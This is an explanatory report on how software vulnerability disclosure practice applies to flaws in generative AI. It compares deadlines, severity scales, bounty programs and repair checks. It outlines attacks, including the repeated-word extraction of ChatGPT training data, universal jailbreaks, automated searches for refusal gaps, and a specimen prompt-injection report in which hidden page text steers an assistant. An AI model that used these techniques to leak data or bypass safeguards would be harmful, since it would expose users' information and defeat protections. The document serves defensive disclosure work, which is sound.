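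Publication affects attackers too. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that vendors responded quickly to immediate disclosure, but that attacks also became more frequent before declining over time. The billing example involves the same trade-off.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the trade-off mathematically. A public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period of secrecy to speed up the patch. In the model, a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch, although vendors often say they need more time to get a patch right.

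Investors' reactions give vendors another reason to care about public disclosure. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when somebody announced a vulnerability in its products. The fall was larger if no patch was ready.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that the threat of publication speeds up fixes for conventional software. However, most of the data are more than twenty years old, and none of the studies covered AI models. A company that doesn't know how to fix a flaw in its model can't release a patch, even under pressure.

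### Google's 90 days and Transluce's 60

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, unless a patch is due within 14 days. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. VulnCheck normally allows 120 days, but it also gives seven in that case.

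As of November 3, 2026, the public log in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from 2026 as resolved. The median time to resolution was 42 days, and three took longer than 90. Another six reports had passed their deadline without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products, and Google had known about two of them since March 17. A deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a fix, even when the researchers and the vendor work for the same company.

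Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates the behavior of AI systems, has adapted the idea to AI. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently.

A flaw counts as a **security vulnerability** if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. This covers conventional security holes and a small minority of jailbreaks, such as universal ones or those that help with biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

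Behavioral flaws include deception, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. Transluce does not promise developers advance notice of these flaws and decides case by case. It asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help the public. For example, there is little reason to wait if publication would help customers choose a safer product and would do little to help criminals.

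The résumé bias isn't on Transluce's list of examples, but it would almost certainly count as behavioral. The developer probably couldn't retrain the model within 60 days, and publication would help employers more than anyone malicious. Transluce could therefore reasonably publish without telling the developer first. The *Gender Shades* researchers told companies in advance and still saw quick improvements, which suggests that an evaluator loses little by giving some notice.

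| | Google Project Zero | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days | Generally up to 60 days |
| Extension | 14 days, if a patch is nearly ready | By agreement, if the developer is trying to fix the flaw |
| Publication after a fix | 30 days later | No set interval |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | No separate deadline |
| Behavioral flaws | Not covered | Case by case |
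| Developer that retaliates against researchers | No special rule | May get no advance notice |

Transluce may also withhold notice from a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives companies a reason to offer one, since most would rather learn of a flaw privately than from the news. But withholding notice would also put the company's users at risk while the company prepared a fix. Withholding is optional, so Transluce can still warn a hostile company about a dangerous flaw, and probably should.

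A non-disclosure agreement can also override the policy's 60-day limit when Transluce has special access for an evaluation. In that case, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

### The word that made ChatGPT leak

A well-known disclosure shows how a deadline can work for a flaw in an AI model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem," forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model sometimes began producing other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. The team confirmed this by searching nine terabytes of internet text for matches. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than ten thousand passages, some containing personal information.

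The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing in late November. In early August, several other people independently noticed the same odd behavior but didn't realize that the text was training data. Anyone who had realized this could have begun collecting the data almost four months before the paper appeared.

ChatGPT's behavior changed around the time of publication, but the exact timing is unclear. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two security researchers at Dropbox, say in one part of *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI began to block prompts containing a single repeated word after the paper came out, and in another that it had done so by then. When 404 Media tried the attack while reporting on the paper, ChatGPT refused. Soon afterward, the chatbot began to flag such requests as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's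 *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. The timing is consistent with the deadline having prompted OpenAI to act, but also with the company simply having needed three months.

The repair was also too narrow. Breitenbach and Wood found that repeating a longer phrase still worked, and got GPT-4 to recite part of the Book of Genesis. They reported this on January 24, 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, but by January 29 it was blocking those prompts too, and it let Dropbox publish early. OpenAI had acted on a private report within a week, though it already had a filter to extend and the first paper had drawn plenty of attention to the problem.

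Blocking the prompts didn't remove the memorized text from the model. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, report that OpenAI patched their original attack but the underlying problem remained. They also recovered 23 training passages from Google's Gemini, whose first version came out after the 2023 paper.

### The case against publishing early

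Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers little. A typical report covers only one step of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably find another flaw instead. That argument is good for a complicated phone bug but poor for a jailbreak, because even an unskilled person can copy and paste a jailbreak.

Publishing an attack is most dangerous when it works on models that people can download. OpenAI could block repeated words for all its customers at once, but nobody can add a filter to every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. Breitenbach and Wood found that their attack also worked on many popular open-source models. In the billing example, this would mean no upper limit on the number of weeks until a fix, so publishing a seriously harmful attack could do far more damage than keeping quiet. Transluce reserves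 the right to withhold details of such attacks permanently, especially for downloadable models.

The standard defense of publishing is that the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* makes this argument with reason, since another team had discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time. It also argues that early publication helps developers secure future systems. This defense is persuasive for attacks that are easy to find, but less so for one that took experts months, because secrecy may keep it from criminals for quite a while.

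AI strengthens both the case for publishing early and the case for waiting. The security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks the usual 90-day deadline rests on outdated assumptions, including that whoever finds a bug is probably the only person who has found it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Waiting becomes more dangerous if attackers with AI find the same flaws sooner, but publishing does too if they can turn a published description into a working attack within the hour. Tom's Hardware reported that two serious Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public in 2026 before patches were widely available. It is probably sensible to shorten deadlines for flaws that a company can fix quickly, rather than publish everything immediately.

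An investigator can also publish the finding but withhold the means of repeating it, for example by reporting how often a jailbreak worked without printing the prompt. There is no agreed standard for this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises in which people attacked AI models to find their weaknesses, and only three led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behavior. Withholding the prompt makes a claim harder to check, so a company that ignored the report can dismiss the claim as exaggerated. The investigator can reduce that problem by giving the full evidence to a coordinator or another laboratory willing to confirm the result publicly.

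## Which parts of software disclosure practice work for generative AI?

Most of the software process still works for generative AI. A company can receive a report privately, send it to the right team and agree on a publication date, whether the flaw is in an invoice page or an AI model. But several steps assume that the flaw can be reproduced every time, that one company is responsible for it, and that a repair gets rid of it. These assumptions hold for the invoice flaw but fail for many flaws in AI models.

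### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

The analyst needed only one attempt to check the billing bug, but a jailbreak can work on one attempt and fail on the next because a language model's output is usually partly random.

Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time. An analyst who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing it fail every time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the analyst needs 59 tries.

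| How often the attack works | Chance that ten tries all fail | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A script can make 59 tries in a few minutes, but judging the answers takes longer, especially if only a chemist can tell whether a recipe for poison would work.

Ten tries are also too few to tell reliably whether an attack meets a threshold like OpenAI's, which requires hijacking attacks to work at least half the time. An attack that works exactly half the time will succeed fewer than five times in 38% of ten-try tests, and one that works only 40% of the time will succeed at least five times in 37% of them.

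These figures apply only if the analyst and the reporter test the same version of the model. Google warns that a problem can disappear and reappear as the company adjusts a model. If they tested different versions, 59 failures may show only that the versions differ.

The software practice of listing the steps to reproduce a flaw carries over to generative AI, but the report also needs the number of tries, the number of successes and the exact settings. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* describes an attempt at this at the 2024 hacker conference DEF CON 32, where organizers paid bounties for reports that a model had violated its model card, the developer's description of what it should do. Each report covered one topic and included a dataset, built in the British government testing framework Inspect, that showed how often the model departed from its card.

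Some evidence is illegal to send. If an image model produces sexual images of children, even possessing them as proof may be a crime. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has reporters indicate at the start whether such material is involved. If it is, the tool directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Rating severity

Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easy the attack is and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw gets a zero if it damages none of the three, so the résumé bias would get a zero while the billing bug would get a substantial score.

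Microsoft has adapted the same approach to AI. It rates a prompt injection "critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data without the victim doing anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click on something. If the injection only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. The rating for leaked training data depends on how sensitive the data is. Red Hat, a software company that also supplies AI models, defines its top two levels in nearly the same way. It does not count harmful content as a security vulnerability.

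This works well for flaws that expose data or let an attacker act as somebody else, but it gives little help with jailbreaks. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and adds up scores for four things:

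- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors may raise the total but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

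Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner detects it, so the same answer would score zero. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe because a competitor releases a stronger model. That makes sense as a measure of danger to the public, but a rating can go out of date within months.

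The scale also favors Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. On Anthropic's scale, such a jailbreak would rate at or near the bottom. The reasoning may well be right, but a company that has just lost a product for over two weeks shouldn't be the only judge of it.

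*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that US government agencies rate jailbreaks. Its criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's. The main addition is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task by an AI agent.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies usually grade jailbreaks by private criteria and have a reason to understate their severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstand attack. They want companies to publish the criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both test models for jailbreaks and would benefit from better treatment, but an appeal seems a modest request.

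None of these scales would help the analyst who receives the résumé report. A scale for bias would have to account for how many people the model affects and how much the decision matters to them, both of which the judges considered in Twitter's 2021 contest.

### Finding who is responsible

The billing software had one vendor, but several parties may be able to do something about an AI flaw. Suppose the résumé scorer belongs to a recruitment firm that built it on another company's model, and the email assistant that forwarded the bank statements has a similar arrangement. Each party can make a different repair:

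| Who | Repair for the résumé bias | Repair for the hijacked email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to score applicants more evenly | Train the model to ignore instructions inside emails |
| Application maker | Remove names before the model sees a résumé | Ask the user before forwarding anything |
| Customer | Stop relying on the scores | Turn off the assistant's access to email |

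The application maker can often act fastest. It can have the application ask the user before forwarding anything, which stops the theft if the user is paying attention, though the model can still treat the hidden instruction as legitimate. But this protects only that firm's customers, and every other product built on the model still has the problem until the developer deals with it.

An investigator can get some idea of where the fault lies by sending the same prompts directly to the model through its API. If the gap in scores appears there too, the investigator should tell the developer. If it appears only in the recruitment firm's product, the likely cause is something the firm added, such as an instruction to favor applicants without career breaks. When in doubt, the investigator should tell both the developer and the firm.

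Companies also have to decide internally which team handles each report. OpenAI lets its safety and security bounty teams pass reports to each other, so reporters don't have to pick the right team. This software practice carries over easily to generative AI if someone on the receiving team knows what to do with the report.

### When one attack works on several models

Different companies' models often share weaknesses because the companies train them on similar text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse. An attacker can develop a jailbreak on a downloadable model, then try it on a closed one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

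Software has a similar problem when many products include the same faulty component, and coordinators such as CERT/CC exist partly to deal with it. *Policy Pulse* argues that universal jailbreaks likewise call for coordination between companies. But the model developers are direct competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share reports with one another. The reporter has to contact each company and fill in its form.

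Reporting a flaw to several companies may not achieve much. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told companies that invisible characters could manipulate their language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

A non-disclosure agreement may prevent a tester who submits a jailbreak to one company's private bounty from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found current agreements unclear on this, and want them to explicitly permit testers to report shared flaws to other developers and to governments. The public seems unlikely to benefit from keeping the second company uninformed, since only that company can protect its users.

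### Why filtering and retraining are different from a patch

The developer of the billing software can add one check that stops strangers from opening an invoice and affects nobody else. AI companies mostly have two kinds of repair, both less precise.

A company can add a *filter*, usually a classifier that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. After Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It did this within three weeks of the export controls. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model.

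The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Small error rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a service gets ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that stops 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else will block 990 attacks and about 50,000 innocent requests.

*Retraining* changes the model itself. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and no single one contains the flaw. Developers train the model on examples of better behavior, which adjusts many of those numbers at once. This can improve answers to prompts nobody has tried, but it can also change unrelated behavior, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

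Retraining can still help a good deal. OpenAI reports that new training methods made GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. But the improvement came in a new model, so it didn't protect customers still using the old one.

Google has argued that problems with a model's content need long-term work across many disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them on filters, though Anthropic had exceptional reasons to hurry. Google's argument is more convincing for bias, because no filter can detect an unfair score from one answer.

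Neither repair is likely to be permanent. CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples, and that no set of examples covers everything. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a method that automatically searches for gaps in this boundary. It distorts forbidden requests until some get through, then removes the distortion while using the success rate to improve the attack. Software patches can also be incomplete, but a software developer can at least hope to close a particular hole permanently.

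### Checking the fix

CISA's advice to let the reporter confirm the fix also works well for generative AI, as long as the reporter tries the attack enough times. If a jailbreak worked 5% of the time before the repair, ten failed attempts afterward are weak evidence that the repair worked, since there was about a 60% chance of ten failures without it.

If every try fails, a common shortcut for estimating an upper limit on the attack's success rate is to divide three by the number of tries. After 300 failed tries, the reporter can say with 95% confidence that the attack now works no more than about 1% of the time. If it worked more often than that, 300 tries would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

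| Tries with no success | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 1% may still be too high. Someone who can try 100 times without being banned has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore also needs to detect repeated attempts, but it may then ban the reporter who is checking its repair. If it wants the repair checked, it has to protect the reporter's account during the check.

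The table covers only the prompts that the reporter tests. When OpenAI blocked requests to repeat a single word, longer phrases still worked. To catch narrow fixes like this, Transluce may withhold some of the prompts it used and try them after the developer announces a fix. If the developer has blocked all 30 prompts it received but six of the ten it never saw still work, it has probably blocked particular wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. Withholding prompts gives the developer less to work with, so the ones it receives should be representative.

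Even a very long run of failed attacks can't rule out that a new method will work. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against its new defenses. Dividing three by 198,000 puts the success rate below one in 66,000, but this estimate holds only if future attempts resemble past ones, and attackers learn. In April the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, though Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal one for that model.

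Checking whether a bias has been fixed takes even more work, because the investigator has to show that the gap has closed. Suppose about half of all applicants get an interview and the investigator repeats the earlier test with 1,560 queries per group. Even if the new results show no gap, the true difference could be as large as 3.5 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 19,200 queries per group.

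### Recording the flaw publicly

CVE records work well for the software around a model, such as Cursor's editor, because customers learn which versions to replace.

They work less well for a model that people use over the internet, because customers have nothing to install and the company may change the model without changing its name. A public record would still be useful to the recruitment firm that built a product on the model, to researchers who want to know whether a flaw has returned, and to buyers comparing developers. The record could include the success rate, the dates and the result of the repair without including the prompt.

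*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* explores what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. According to the paper, academics know a lot about flaws in learning algorithms but have no clear way to reach the people who run systems that use those algorithms. A shared catalog would help with that. The paper considers numbers both for algorithms and for individual models. If a weakness comes from a common training method, one number could cover thousands of models, many of which may behave slightly differently, while numbering each model separately could add thousands of entries for the same weakness.

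*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate catalog, Common Flaws and Exposures, for safety problems and bias. The reporter and the model's provider would first analyze the problem together, and a neutral body would then assign it a number. The proposal sensibly requires statistical evidence for a claim of bias. But it relies on the provider to take part, so the process could stall if the provider never answered.

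In the meantime, an investigator can use the AI Incident Database. It accepts anonymous reports about any company's system, including reports of flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone, according to Longpre and colleagues' comparison. That makes it a better place than the CVE catalog to report the résumé bias, though the developer doesn't have to respond.

### How the companies' programs compare

The companies have tried quite different combinations of scope, payment and secrecy:

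| Program | What it accepts | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | None | Findings, once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a preset challenge | $50,000 | Nothing that the non-disclosure agreement covers |
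| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of bans | $7,500 | No rule in the launch announcement |
| Google, AI products | Mainly attacks on users' accounts and data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Findings, after reasonable notice |

The $7,500 figure for OpenAI comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and the information about Google's bonuses comes from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

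OpenAI's biology program avoids much of the argument about severity by setting a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the version that opened in April, required a single prompt to get answers to all five questions from a new conversation without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would earn the full reward, which was then $25,000. A fixed test is easy to judge, but someone whose jailbreak gets answers to only four of the five dangerous questions is not guaranteed any reward. The program's agreement also covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

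Google is at the other extreme on secrecy. It requires reporters to give it time to fix a flaw but doesn't try to control what they publish afterward, a policy it sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence." It also comments on drafts that reporters send it. But its AI program excludes jailbreaks, so it has not had to apply the policy to the findings that are hardest to publish safely.

Google's rule against rewarding answers that are already available online resembles Anthropic's test of capability gain. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also rule out rewards when an AI product finds a vulnerability in open-source software that a public scanner could find.

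One of Anthropic's two programs shows that a company can accept jailbreak reports without demanding silence. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, and the finder may tell other developers about it. In the biology program, a tester needs consent to say that a jailbreak existed, even after it is repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks because the government put pressure on it over Fable 5, not because the risks differ, but this is a guess about motive. A company could reasonably be more secretive about biological weapons. That would justify hiding the prompts and answers, but it doesn't explain why a tester needs consent to mention a jailbreak that has been repaired.

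The secrecy also makes the programs hard to evaluate. Google disclosed the number of reports in its first year and had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Outsiders cannot tell how many people have bypassed the biology safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI, or how long fixes took.

An open email address can be worse than a restrictive program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address at xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. With Microsoft's severity table, investigators at least know in advance how the company will rate what they find, even though the table isn't a bounty.

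### Who could run a shared system?

CERT/CC's experience suggests that AI doesn't need an entirely new institution. Its staff drew up a list of disclosure problems for internet-connected household and industrial devices, and CERT/CC has since updated it because many of the same problems turned up in AI and other networked systems.

Two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also started from existing practice. In the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, they consider how far software methods can help with ways around a model's safeguards. According to Professional Security, they began with the NCSC's ordinary disclosure toolkit and suggested principles for both paid and unpaid programs. They also drew on the institute's experience of judging a contest in which people attacked AI agents. They think bounties could help keep safeguards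 effective after a model's release, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports. Their advice is voluntary and concerns safeguards, so it offers little to someone reporting bias.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that the existing disclosure system has no precedent for judging the impact of flaws in machine learning. It proposes a parallel process for flaws of every kind, including bias, with an independent panel to settle disputes. In most company programs, the company that made the model also decides whether a report is valid, and the panel would address that weakness. It would need funding, and statisticians as well as security specialists.

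The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, one of which requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce wrote its policy to meet this requirement. A developer dealing with such an evaluator knows what to expect, but the requirement does not oblige the developer to reply.

FLARE-AI lets a reporter send one form to dozens of developers, coordinators and databases at once, instead of filling in the same form many times. The form has about 30 fields, six of them required, and asks only the questions that fit the flaw, so someone reporting bias doesn't have to describe an attacker. Sending a report to more recipients doesn't help if none of them read it. Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool produces more reports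 or faster repairs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would check jailbreaks, grade them by one set of criteria, notify every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take. The companies would fund the bounties. CNAS proposes something similar inside the US government, where officials would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorize publication.

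A clearinghouse outside government seems the better choice for most reports. Companies have good reason to fear telling the government about a jailbreak after what happened to Fable 5, and researchers may not want officials to decide what they can publish. A clearinghouse that depends on AI companies for money might treat them leniently, but publishing its grading criteria and repair times would make that easier to detect. Officials would still need to hear quickly about the few jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon.

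### A specimen report

The report below describes a harmless, invented flaw in an invented product. It gives the details an analyst needs to reproduce the flaw and a plan for checking the repair. The résumé investigator could use the same form, but would replace the success rate with the interview rates for men and women and attach all the answers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Hidden text on a recipe page makes the assistant recommend purple plates |
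| Reporter | A. Tester, independent |
| Product | Pantry Helper 4.2, a cooking assistant from Fennel Apps |
| Model | Bramble 3 from Bramble AI, according to Pantry Helper's "About" page |
| Access and settings | Paid account on the website, default settings, in Canada; a new conversation for each try |
| Test dates | November 9–10, 2026 |
| Kind of flaw | Prompt injection |
| Harm so far | None known |
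| Possible misuse | Somebody could hide a harmful instruction in the same way. The reporter did not test this |
| Illegal material | None |
| Expected behavior | The assistant summarizes the recipe and ignores hidden instructions |
| Actual behavior | Some summaries tell the user to serve the dish on a purple plate, which the visible recipe never mentions |
| Steps | 1. Open the attached test page in Pantry Helper. 2. Ask for a summary, using the attached wording. 3. Look for "purple plate" in the answer. 4. Repeat in a new conversation |
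| Result | 14 successes in 200 tries, or 7% (95% confidence interval: about 4% to 11%) |
| Comparison | No successes in 200 tries on the same page without the hidden text |
| Tries needed to confirm | About 75, for a 95% chance of at least one success even if the true rate is only 4% |
| Likely source | The model. The same page sent directly to Bramble 3 produced 11 successes in 200 tries |
| Other companies' models | Not tested |
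| Suggested severity | Low. Pantry Helper cannot send messages, spend money or open private files |
| Suggested repair | Fennel Apps could remove invisible text before the model reads a page. Bramble AI could train the model to ignore such instructions |
| Check after the repair | 300 tries with the reported wording and 300 with wordings that the reporter has held back. No successes in either set would put each rate below about 1% |
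| Attachments | Both test pages, the script, and all 600 answers with their times |
| Who knows | Fennel Apps and Bramble AI, both notified on November 11, 2026. The flaw is not public |
| Planned publication | January 10, 2027, or earlier if both companies confirm a repair |
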